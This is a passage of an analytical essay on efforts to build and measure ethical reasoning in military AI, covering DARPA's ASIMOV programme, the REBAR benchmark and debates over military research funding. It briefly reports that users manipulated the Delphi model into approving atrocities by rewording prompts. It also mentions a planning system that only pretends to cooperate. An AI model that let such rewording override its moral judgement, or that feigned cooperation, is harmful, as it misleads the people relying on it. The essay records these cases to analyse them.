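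For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues at the software company Kitware wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the answers by six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that people's past conduct affects what they deserve. They then prompted openly available language models to show more or less of a given attribute and checked whether the models' answers changed accordingly.

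If two people have identical wounds and one of them set off the bomb, a model set to consider moral desert should treat the innocent person first, while a model set to ignore it should disregard who caused the wounds. Both can get a perfect score because the score measures how well a model follows its setting, even though the first setting would conflict with most codes of medical ethics. DARPA's In the Moment programme may well produce software whose choices a commander can predict, which matters in an emergency, but someone still has to decide whose judgement the software should follow.

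### Delphi

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a civilian counterpart to these projects. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained the model on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. A user could type in a situation and receive a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". According to the first version of their paper, human judges accepted 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for the language model GPT-3 without extra training.

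The paper acknowledges funding from DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, which was about everyday reasoning and had no particular focus on weapons. The acknowledgement doesn't show how much of the work DARPA paid for, or whether the agency asked for a model of moral judgement.

Users soon found that they could get Delphi to approve of atrocities by adding that the atrocities would make everybody happy. The model agreed with people on more than nine questions in ten, but it could still be badly wrong when someone phrased a question in an unusual way. An enemy trying to manipulate a weapon would look for those phrasings.

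### ASIMOV

DARPA's solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), called for quantitative benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a particular system is to act ethically in it. The program is named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories explore how robots could obey simple ethical laws and still do harm. DARPA would not fund the development of autonomous systems or algorithms for them.

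DARPA imagined a scale of "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use. With it, a test official might one day rate a drone "Responsible 5" or "Equitable 8". DARPA didn't expect ASIMOV to produce the full scale.

The test case is an autonomous weapon system that searches for targets on the ground. DARPA reasoned that lethal weapons are the hardest case and therefore the most demanding test. They are certainly hard, because the enemy tries to deceive them and information is scarce. But a benchmark that works for air strikes might be of little use for software that selects people to watch or detain, where the main worry could be privacy or wrongful arrest.

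DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. In the first, every team would break the principles into measurable parts and build a simulator that could generate endless variations of a scenario, as seen by cameras, lasers and radar. The teams would test their benchmarks on existing software. DARPA could then drop teams or narrow their work. The second phase, which the government could decline, would add harder scenarios, such as an enemy who pretends to be a civilian or an order that creates a dilemma even within the law of war. A government team would check the results and might collect real sensor data to compare with the simulations.

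In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors for its ASIMOV programme: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab's American subsidiary, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales in Australia. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Kitware (2024) reported that its contract was worth $3.9 million. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and MIT Partner with DARPA on ASIMOV Programme* reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had joined Saab.

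The Australian project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", was unusual because its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, came from a humanities school. He told ASU News that earlier international discussion had been too general and that his team wanted to evaluate whether particular systems were ethically ready for the battlefield.

Lockheed Martin and RTX make weapons, so they were helping to design a test that their own products might later have to pass. DICE avoids that problem by barring its testing teams from building adaptors. ASIMOV's safeguard is a government team that evaluates the benchmarks independently.

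DARPA didn't oversell the idea. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", said T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager.

### From five principles to things a computer can count

The teams had to start from the Pentagon's five AI principles and work downwards. The solicitation gives an example for each:

| Principle | Example of an attribute | What a team would look for |
|---|---|---|
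| Responsible | Exercise care | Operators and systems took the care that the situation required |
| Equitable | Minimise bias | Developers took deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers used methods, data and documents that others can audit |
| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | The system can disengage or shut down if it behaves in an unintended way |
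| Governable | Fulfil intended function | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences |

Two of these examples, for the equitable and traceable principles, are about how developers behaved. A simulated flight can't show whether they kept good records. The example for "reliable" is also odd, because the original principles put the ability to shut a system down under "governable". An off switch could therefore raise either score, depending on how the chart's designer classified it.

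The level below these attributes consists of "observables", which a computer can record during a test. DARPA suggested dozens, including whether the system identified the target, how close people and property were, whether a target was on a no-strike list, how much collateral damage the system expected, and whether it had an alternative. Many of these come from inside the system's reasoning, so DARPA wanted "test ports" where an evaluator can read intermediate steps as well as the final decision.

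Requiring software to make the right decision for the right reason is demanding, but it is a good requirement. A drone that spares a bus because it recognised children on board is safer than one that spares it because the camera failed, even though both drones appear to behave the same way. The requirement also means that software can't take the full test if its maker keeps its workings secret. DARPA required the test software to be open to inspection, or at least open enough for the government team to check the result.

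### Coverage, repeatability and compactness

DARPA judged the benchmarks by three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | The share of similar trials that give the same result | 30 of 50 variations: 60% | 68% | 95% |
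| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs | 100 inputs reduced to 40: 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

All three describe the benchmark rather than the weapon, so every drone tested could score terribly on a benchmark with 95 per cent coverage.

**Coverage** measures how often an official can use the benchmark. In DARPA's example, the benchmark cannot assess 200 of the 1,000 scenarios, perhaps because it has no way to deal with fog or a changed order. The solicitation says that it should assess the other 800 "correctly, or without outputting an error", but the second standard is much weaker, because a benchmark can give a wrong assessment without outputting an error.

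A hypothetical benchmark could give level 5 to any strike a commander has approved and level 1 to every other strike. It would have 100 per cent coverage on the looser reading, because it could rate all 1,000 scenarios, even though its ratings would involve no moral judgement.

On the stricter reading, someone has to know the correct rating beforehand. In the speech contests of the 1980s, anyone could check the written record of what the speaker had said, but there is no such record of whether a strike was proportionate. In practice, the government team decides whether a benchmark's coverage is acceptable, and the "user community" decides how many conditions it must cover, which DARPA expected to be more than 100. High coverage therefore shows that the benchmark handles the cases its users had in mind in a way the government finds acceptable.

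**Repeatability** shows whether irrelevant details change the rating. DARPA's examples of such details are a missing test port, or radar data in place of camera images. With 30 matching results out of 50, the benchmark in the example would fail even the first phase. (The targets of 68 and 95 per cent are roughly the shares of a normal distribution that lie within one and two standard deviations of the average, which may be where DARPA got them.)

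Here too the solicitation contains two definitions. The example counts the trials that return the same score, but the table of targets counts the trials that return the correct level. Suppose a team runs 50 variations of a strike, and in two of them a school bus stops beside the target. One benchmark's rating changes both times because of the bus, while another's does not.

| | Notices the bus | Ignores the bus |
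|---|---|---|
| Trials with the same score | 48 of 50: 96% | 50 of 50: 100% |
| Trials with the correct level | 50 of 50: 100% | 48 of 50: 96% |

Both benchmarks meet the second-phase target under either definition, and the worse benchmark scores higher under the definition in DARPA's example. A careful team would leave the bus out of a repeatability test because it is not a minor variation, but the team would have to know which details matter morally before it started counting.

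Compactness matters because people are unlikely to use a test that needs hundreds of measurements if 40 will do. DARPA did not set a compactness target in advance, leaving it to be agreed during the first phase. The shorter version of the benchmark has to keep 90 per cent of the coverage from that phase and reach 95 per cent repeatability. A team that had just met the first-phase coverage target of 80 per cent would therefore need only 72 per cent coverage from its shortened version, but DARPA also lists 95 per cent as the coverage target for the second phase. DARPA may have meant the 95 per cent target to apply only to the full version.

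DARPA wanted teams to calculate an "impact factor" for every measurement. Whether an enemy soldier is trying to surrender might affect the rating in only one scenario out of 100, so its average impact would be very low, even though it is the most important input in that scenario. A team that removed the inputs with the lowest average impact could therefore get an excellent compactness score while deleting the rules for rare atrocities.

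A benchmark could do well on all three measures and still apply a bad moral standard consistently and at low cost. The measures are still worth using, because nobody should rely on a benchmark that gives a drone level 7 on Monday and level 3 on Tuesday for the same flight.

### Whose ethics?

DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent central to ASIMOV. It limits the programme to doctrine, the principles of international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and "ethical standards that can be enumerated". This is close to what DICE calls mission alignment, but with more attention to the law.

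The limit has practical advantages. Commanders, lawyers and engineers can look up a rule of engagement and argue about whether the software broke it, whereas nobody could test a weapon against all of moral philosophy. But some moral skill involves noticing things that no list includes, such as signs that the people in a crowd have just been bereaved. An evaluator can add grief to the list once somebody has thought of it, but the weapon may encounter another unlisted case before anyone thinks to add it.

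The solicitation is a little broader than that sentence suggests. Teams could propose extra principles, and DARPA told applicants to consider the ethics of going to war as well as of conduct within it. It is hard to see what a team would measure on the first question, since a drone searching for a radar has no information about whether the war is just.

DARPA also planned an outside group on ethical, legal and societal implications, under a separate contract. The group would advise the teams on how to break down military values, help define the test conditions, assess the ethics of the simulated scenes from a human point of view, and review how ethically the software performed. DARPA wanted it to contribute ideas from beyond military values.

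The group has no veto. The solicitation commits DARPA to reviewing the group's advice, but not to following it. The group has more say over the exact definition of compactness, which DARPA, the group and military operators were all to agree on. An adviser who understood the surrender problem could have used that to insist on keeping some inputs, however rarely they matter. DARPA also planned a panel of outside technical experts, who would receive versions of the benchmarks at least twice a year and try them out.

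### A DARPA-funded benchmark in use

DARPA's statements about publication were inconsistent. In the solicitation, it expected teams to need its permission to publish anything, because the work might reveal how military systems perform. In December 2024, it said the work would be public and the tools open to everyone.

The most complete public result so far is a benchmark called REBAR. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges DARPA funding but doesn't name the programme, which is almost certainly ASIMOV. The team includes researchers from Kitware, and the benchmark uses readiness levels, test ports and the five principles. Its simulator comes from Duality, which works with the Kitware and CoVar teams on ASIMOV, according to Duality AI (2025). The paper was approved for public release and came out in May 2026.

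Diller and colleagues divided the five principles into 43 key attributes, then into 121 values, actions and behaviours, and then into 135 observables. A language model turns a written description of a mission into settings for the simulator, and other software produces thousands of variations. After each simulated flight, REBAR calculates the difficulty of the task for every observable, from 0 to 100, and the share of runs in which the system succeeded, which it calls confidence.

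A task's difficulty comes from tables that users can adjust. For spotting a vehicle from a drone, the example table rates the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, each on its own scale. The lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the whole task. If light rain is rated 20, moderate fog 30, and the time of day and altitude both above 50, the task has a difficulty of 20.

Diller and colleagues chose the lowest rating so that nobody could use an easy success to claim readiness for hard conditions. But this rule can make failure on a hard test look like failure on an easy one. In the same table, dry weather has a rating of 10, so finding a vehicle through the thickest fog also has a difficulty of 10 if it isn't raining. The paper calls this scale "ethical difficulty", but everything in the example concerns visibility to a camera, and a strike in perfect visibility can still pose a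 serious moral problem.

The next step combines the observables, and the paper works through an example with three of them, at difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. In run 1 the system succeeds at all three. REBAR takes the lowest, so the score is 30, with 100 per cent confidence. In run 2 the system fails the easiest task, and REBAR takes the lowest of the ones it passed:

run 1: min(30, 80, 50) = 30, confidence 3/3

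run 2: min(80, 50) = 50, confidence 2/3

average: score 40, confidence 83%

A system that had passed everything twice would have a readiness score of 30, and failing a task raised the score to 40. A buyer who looked only at this score could choose the worse weapon. Diller and colleagues point out that the score can rise when confidence falls, so they report the two numbers together.

To test REBAR, the team wrote software for a simulated four-rotor drone that searches an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 simulated settings with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone recognised civilians and enemy vehicles well and nearly always completed its mission, but it was poor at refraining from marking targets when civilians were nearby, even in low-difficulty settings. The researchers concluded that it shouldn't operate where civilians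 are likely to be.

This result is useful because a single overall score would have hidden the problem, since the drone was good at most of what REBAR measured. A sponsor that wanted only reassurance would not have cleared the paper for release. But the problem was fairly easy to detect. The drone had to be confident of what it saw, from several angles and over several frames, before it engaged a target, and none of the conditions described in the paper concerns bystanders. Apparently nobody had written a rule about them, and the benchmark revealed the gap. A harder test would use a drone that is designed to protect civilians but sometimes fails to.

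Diller and colleagues admit that people with two kinds of expertise have to build each chart of principles by hand, and that a simulation can't show whether a physical off switch works. They don't take the obvious next step of comparing REBAR's ratings with the judgements of lawyers or ethicists.

### Weighing one value against another

Once ethics has been broken into parts, the parts have to be recombined. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, looked for a way to do this without asking a human during each of thousands of simulated battles. They work at the University of New South Wales and acknowledge Pentagon funding. The university has an ASIMOV contract, so the paper may belong to that programme, though the evidence is weaker than for REBAR.

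One approach assumes that good measures of ethical values already exist, and uses statistics from simulations to decide how much weight each value should get. A value that varies a lot between situations gets more weight because it helps to distinguish them. The researchers accept that, as a result, casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario.

This makes some sense for choosing between courses of action, since the number of deaths can't help anyone pick a plan if every plan kills 50 people. But that number is the most important one for deciding whether to carry out any of the plans.

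Their example has two types of situation and two values, force protection (the military benefit of attacking) and proportionality. The figures are artificial. In scenario 1, protecting the force has an average value of 15 and proportionality a value of 4. In scenario 2, the values are 8 and 10. A higher total means that the situation is better suited to the autonomous weapon. The team calculated the weights in three ways:

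| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between the values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Two methods favour using the weapon in scenario 1, where the military benefit is large, while the method that involves an expert favours using it in scenario 2. Akay and colleagues reasonably conclude that human judgement matters. But proportionality got 93 per cent of the weight because the simulation departed further from the expert's forecast for proportionality than for force protection, not because the expert said it deserved that much. Both differences were small.

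The information formula gives more weight to a value whose variation is similar in both scenarios, which is the opposite of the paper's aim. The remaining formula always gives equal weights when there are only two values, regardless of the simulation results. Better formulas could correct both faults, but they couldn't establish how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth, because the simulations contain no information about that.

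In this scheme, the human commander makes the final decision, choosing from a few options after the simulations finish. However, the team adds that an autonomous weapon could use the same method by itself to decide whether to fire. The statistical weights would then determine the choice, with no options for a commander to review.

### What happened to ASIMOV

CoVar received its contract in October 2024. If the other teams started at about the same time, the first phase would have ended in late 2025 and the second in late 2026. On that schedule, DARPA would have been choosing teams for the second phase at about the time Hegseth issued his AI strategy in January 2026. That month he also publicly rejected "equitable AI", one of the five things that ASIMOV is meant to measure.

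There seems to be no public record of which teams continued, whether the second phase took place, or how any benchmark scored on coverage, repeatability or compactness. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists no results or end date. This lack of information is only weak evidence that the programme was cancelled, because DARPA often says little about a programme while it is running.

REBAR is weak evidence in the other direction. The paper appeared in May, four months after the strategy, and still listed "equitable" among its five principles, with its old definition. But the work behind it may date from the first phase, and clearing a paper for release doesn't commit DARPA to funding more of the work.

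Dropping the word "equitable" might change less than it appears to. A drone might, for example, mistake 1 per cent of farmers for fighters in one region and 6 per cent in another, where farmers carry long tools. An official could call that a bias and measure it under "equitable", or call it an error and measure it under "reliable". In REBAR, one attribute can count towards several principles, so some of the measurements would remain if the team deleted a principle. But the team could lose its reason to compare the two regions, because an average error rate of 3 or 4 per cent might look acceptable.

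A benchmark built on official rules also has to change when the rules do. DARPA wanted the harder scenarios to test whether weapons complied with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported that the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on AI weapons. If the new version allows something the old one forbade, a drone could get a better rating for the same decision in the same simulated village.

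## Is weapons-oriented funding compatible with ethical machines?

Arkin's governor could apply only the rules someone gave it, and ASIMOV's teams measured mainly what the Pentagon counts as ethical. To conclude from this that an armed force can't pay for a machine that really reasons about ethics would conflate three separate questions.

Asking whether weapons-oriented funding is compatible with ethical machines raises three questions. The first is whether the funding can produce a system that reasons well about ethics, which means noticing the morally relevant facts, weighing them sensibly and reaching conclusions that people could defend. The second is whether it will do so in practice, given what sponsors want. The third is whether it is ethical for a researcher to take part. The answers can differ, since a sponsor might be able to pay for an excellent moral reasoner but never want one,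 and a researcher could do wrong by joining a project that succeeds.

### The case against

The argument for incompatibility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can reason well about ethics only if it is free to reach any conclusion.
2. A weapons sponsor rules some conclusions out, such as refusing the mission.
3. So a system built with a weapons sponsor's money will reason only within permitted limits, and will not reason well.

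Ethical reasoning doesn't need that much freedom. A judge who thinks a sentencing law is too harsh normally has to apply it, and a soldier may have to defend a bridge that he considers worthless. Their roles limit what they may do, but both can still reason about ethics. They can think the law or the order is wrong, and the judge can say so in her ruling.

One weakness of the comparison with people is that judges and soldiers formed their moral views before they took the job, and they can usually leave it. A machine that had learned ethics entirely from rules of engagement would have nothing to compare those rules with. This applies to Arkin's governor, but less to a large language model, whose training data includes philosophy, history and soldiers' memoirs. A more defensible premise would be that a good moral reasoner must be able to conclude that an order is wrong and *report* that conclusion,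 even if people then decide what happens.

The claim about sponsors is also too broad. The laws of war forbid some orders, and soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal ones. A general who wants to avoid prosecution has good reason to want weapons that won't carry out such orders either. The Army paid for Arkin's governor, whose main function is to withhold fire.

A weapons sponsor probably won't allow a machine to conclude that a *lawful* order is wrong and refuse it. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his own work. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of commercial models suggests the same reluctance. Unfortunately, moral reasoning would add the most in judging lawful missions, because military lawyers already look for unlawful ones.

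Even with both premises narrowed in this way, the conclusion doesn't follow. A sponsor decides what it buys and uses, but it can also fund things it never uses. In 1968 DARPA gave a grant to Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied how people can resist governments without violence. Horgan recounts in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* that the grant helped Sharp begin a series of books that reportedly inspired the movements that overthrew governments in Serbia and elsewhere. Sharp argued that defence departments should pay for research into alternatives to violence. If DARPA could fund Sharp's work, it could fund a machine that is free to criticise lawful missions.

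One grant from 1968 doesn't show what sponsors usually do. In 2005, a defence contractor paid Horgan, a science journalist, for ideas about fighting terrorism. He proposed spreading Sharp's writings, and the contractor rejected the idea as "too political".

Weapons sponsors have lasting reasons not to ask for a machine that reports that lawful missions are wrong, so they probably won't get one unless somebody insists. This prediction is all that remains of the case against compatibility. ASIMOV fits it, since none of the programme's three measures would reward such a report. But there have been few programmes of this kind, and the prediction doesn't cover what weapons funding could achieve.

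### The case for

The opposing argument has the same form:

1. Armed forces will build autonomous weapons anyway.
2. Weapons with ethical constraints will do less harm than weapons without them.
3. So the research on ethical constraints should have funding.

Arkin goes further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), giving six reasons why robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information faster. It feels no fear or anger. It need not share the human tendency to make new information fit expectations under stress, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report any crimes.

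Arkin supports this with a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged their property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

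These figures set a low standard for robots, but they are not evidence that any robot beats it. Some of Arkin's reasons also support removing soldiers from danger rather than removing humans from the decision. Like a robot, a drone pilot on another continent can wait without fear. Arkin answers that distance creates its own moral problem, because people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as human. He may be right, but then robots should be compared with remote pilots, and a survey of frightened and angry troops on the ground can't settle that comparison.

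Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was one of Arkin's main critics. He argued that better sensors wouldn't enable a robot to tell civilians from fighters, because the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could code. People make the distinction by using common sense to judge what others are doing and why. He thought judging proportionality also needed a person.

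Arkin replies that a robot doesn't need all of a person's moral abilities, only the ability to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations. He expects this to happen "not soon and not easily". His reply is a good one for a robot hunting submarines in the open ocean, where an ethical machine has hardly anything to reason about. Sharkey's objection is much harder to answer in a crowded village, where ethical reasoning could save the most people. His point about code is somewhat weaker now, because systems that learn from examples don't need the written definition he said was missing. But his point about common sense is no weaker, as the REBAR drone showed when it marked targets with civilians nearby.

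Sharkey also denied that these weapons are inevitable. Arkin thinks a ban would be about as successful as Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. But governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army depended on them, and have largely followed the ban. Even Arkin, who treats lethal robots as inevitable, supports a moratorium on deploying them until they can meet international standards. He objects only to an outright ban, which he calls premature.

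Even if somebody will certainly build the weapons, it doesn't follow that any particular researcher should help. When Microsoft was competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, some of its employees heard that another company would take the work if theirs refused. They answered that they would ask that company's workers to refuse too, and that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position", according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. This is a fair answer to someone who uses inevitability as an excuse, but it is less convincing against Arkin, who wants to change what the weapons do.

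Whether constrained weapons do less harm also depends on how often commanders use them:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

Suppose human crews kill an average of 0.2 civilians per strike, and a robot with ethical constraints halves this to 0.1. If commanders order 100 strikes with human crews, 20 civilians die. If they order 300 with the robot, because it puts none of their own troops at risk and has a reputation for being humane, 30 die, despite the lower rate per strike. Arkin mentions the danger that robots will make it easier to go to war, and says he has answered it elsewhere, but no robot design can control how often governments decide to fight.

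Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has made two objections. In 2007 he argued that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, since neither could predict what it would do, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that nobody should use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. This reply works well when a commander sends a robot somewhere its makers have said is unsafe, but poorly when everyone has taken proper care and the robot still does something unexpected.

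Sparrow concedes more to Arkin in a later paper, *Robots and Respect* (2016). He reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, and finds the case for autonomous weapons in restricted settings stronger than the critics have admitted. His own objection is that killing by machine fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, however accurate the machine is. He acknowledges that this objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that people use to kill, what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. He still thinks the objection is strong enough to justify a ban. Readers who care mainly about how many people die will probably disagree, and no experiment could show they are wrong.

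The case for funding this research also does not establish that the money should come from a weapons sponsor. The Pentagon has realistic data and can make its suppliers use the results, but a civilian funder would have less reason to mind if the research concluded that a weapon should not be deployed. Arkin hopes to protect civilians "ideally without eroding mission performance", and a military sponsor's commitment to protecting them will be hardest to rely on when those aims conflict.

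### Wiener, Parnas and Kuipers

The third question is about complicity, which means knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong and so sharing responsibility for it. How serious it is depends on what the contributor knew, how much difference the help made, and whether there was a reasonable alternative. Three scientists who refused military work had quite different reasons.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener published his refusal in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and that guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians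 indiscriminately".

Wiener knew that the man could get the paper from the government, so he called his protest *pro forma*. *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article for a socialist newspaper, described the refusal as honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener himself soon argued against relying on refusal. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, he concedes that scientists who suppress such work mostly leave it to less responsible people. His refusal makes more sense as a decision about his own part in the killing than as an attempt to stop the missiles.

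Wiener was also partly wrong about the missiles. Better guidance later let armies hit one building without destroying the district around it, and Arkin notes that Human Rights Watch has called using precision weapons in cities a moral imperative. But long-range missiles also came to carry nuclear warheads, as Wiener feared. People who refuse to work on a technology have to guess how others will use it, just as people who agree do.

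David Parnas, a software engineer, did not object to weapons work in general. He had advised the US Navy for more than a decade by 1985, when he joined a panel on computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that the panel's ten members received $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned about two months after the invitation and wrote eight essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

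Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that the programmers of a missile defence system couldn't know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. They also couldn't test the system under realistic conditions or correct it during a very short war. Much of this applies to a weapon that reasons about ethics, because its designers can't foresee every deception or test it on real civilians. But missile defence had to work almost perfectly the first time, while Arkin's robot only has to do better than soldiers, and an army could start with easy missions and study the results.

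Parnas also objected to several colleagues who told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest, when the public was paying for protection from nuclear war. He added that funding research this way was inefficient, because most of the officials who chose the projects couldn't judge them. A researcher who doubts that anyone can measure a weapon's ethics could still join ASIMOV honestly, since DARPA openly shared that doubt, but it would be dishonest to join while letting DARPA believe that success was likely.

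By 1987 Parnas's position had changed. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with Peace Magazine, he says that he would never work on nuclear weapons but might work on precise conventional weapons that spared bystanders. He wanted no more contracts with the US military because he expected it to misuse even reasonable weapons, though he would consider helping a smaller country such as Canada. On this view, the ethics of a weapon depend heavily on who will own it, and no benchmark for the weapon can measure that.

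Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas, refused all military money. After he finished his doctorate in the 1970s, the only agency interested in his research on how people and robots form mental maps wanted to build smart cruise missiles. He moved to medical AI instead, and later explained his refusal in an essay. He accepts that the military pays for some virtuous research, but a scientist who turned down only the worst projects would send a less clear message. He told Trinity News that his refusal is "a testimony, and a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful".

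Kuipers is a pacifist, but one of his reasons for refusing military funding doesn't depend on pacifism. In The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*, he describes what he saw happen to colleagues. A researcher starts with a harmless project. At the first renewal, the sponsor asks for a military example in the proposal, and at the next, a military application. Later the researcher visits commanders to persuade them that the work will help in the field. Each step is small, and students' salaries depend on taking it. After ten or twenty years, the researcher considers those early scruples naive. Kuipers gives no names or numbers, so his account can't show how common this is, but it explains how a researcher could end up building weapons without ever deciding to.

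Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who call AI researchers "implicated" in war, also recommend refusing military money, but they recognise that a doctoral student, especially a foreign one, risks much more by refusing than a professor with a permanent job. They suggest that those who can't refuse should look critically at how their research serves military aims and consider ways to "sabotage" that use through collective action. If they mean labour strikes and public protest, this resembles what Parnas did, but secretly damaging a system would have the same fault as the strike planner that pretends to cooperate, because soldiers and civilians could die when equipment fails without warning.

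### Researchers who accept

Most academics in these fields who get the chance take military money, and many have thought about it. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014) lists DARPA and several parts of the Army and Navy among Arkin's past funders. He justifies this by arguing that civilians are already dying because soldiers break the rules. If research could reduce those deaths, refusing to do it also has victims, although nobody can identify them.

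Others defend military funding because it supports useful science. Douglas Osheroff, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worked as a student on an Air Force project that used infrared light to look into the centre of the galaxy. The Air Force wanted a map of the bright background to help it pick out incoming missiles. Osheroff knew this and told The Village Voice that the work was good for both science and defence. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who opposed Reagan's missile defence plan, always advised friends to take its money and do useful physics, because otherwise the government would waste it. Parnas rejected almost exactly this reasoning. Zimmerman's friends would do some good with money that would be spent anyway, but their names and results would also make a doubtful project look more respectable.

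Some researchers accept military funding because they think their country is entitled to defend itself. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist who has written about military brain research, told an audience at Horgan's university that he is not a pacifist. He thinks some new weapons could be morally better than old ones, since a gas that knocks people out is more humane than a bomb. On this view, each military research project needs open debate. Much military research is also purely protective, such as work on sensors that detect nerve gas or a treatment that stops bleeding, and a pacifist could want both.

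Researchers also have practical reasons to accept military funding. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told The Village Voice that in many fields only the Pentagon will pay, so most people can't afford to exclude it. A student opinion piece in The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) argues that cutting ties with defence companies would harm non-military research and might raise tuition fees. These reasons matter when the work is merely uncomfortable, but they are weak justifications for work that would be seriously wrong. A laboratory head who refuses a grant on principle may also be deciding for students who don't share that principle.

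Experience can also change people's minds in this direction. In *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (2020), an online discussion, one mathematician describes joining a military-funded project on designing complex systems. He found he was badly suited to practical work, whoever paid for it, but he didn't regret trying. He thought losing his "purity" about military funding might even have been good.

A dilemma from the philosopher John Passmore is a useful test for all of them. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who refuses military money, kept a version of it on his noticeboard. A scientist who takes the Navy's money knowing that the work will be useless to the Navy is cheating, while one who knows that it will be useful must take responsibility for the outcome.

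Researchers can avoid the charge of cheating by being frank about the odds that their work will have a military use, since sponsors of basic research expect most of it to have none. Responsibility for how the work is used is harder to avoid, even when the project sounds peaceful. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon who also refuses military money, told Connecticut Public (2014) that a DARPA rescue robot able to drive a car and use a jackhammer could also handle an assault rifle. But responsibility covers good outcomes too, so Arkin could accept Passmore's condition and say he is willing to answer for the civilians his robots harm, provided he also gets credit for those they spare.

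Scientists can also influence these weapons without building them. The 2025 position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* urges AI researchers to help write the rules for AI weapons, because regulators need to know how the models behave. Researchers with military experience would probably be better at this, though those without military funding might be easier to trust.

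### The same work for a civilian sponsor

Suppose a civilian science agency pays a university team to build the ethical reasoner that DARPA would have funded. The code, tests and published papers would be the same, and anyone could use them, including the Pentagon.

Civilian funding doesn't affect Sharkey's objection, because a robot's ability to recognise civilians doesn't depend on who pays for it. Nor does it affect Parnas's doubts about testing or Sparrow's two objections, which all concern the weapon, or Arkin's hope of saving lives. Wiener would hardly be reassured either, because the missile builder he refused to give information to could now download it.

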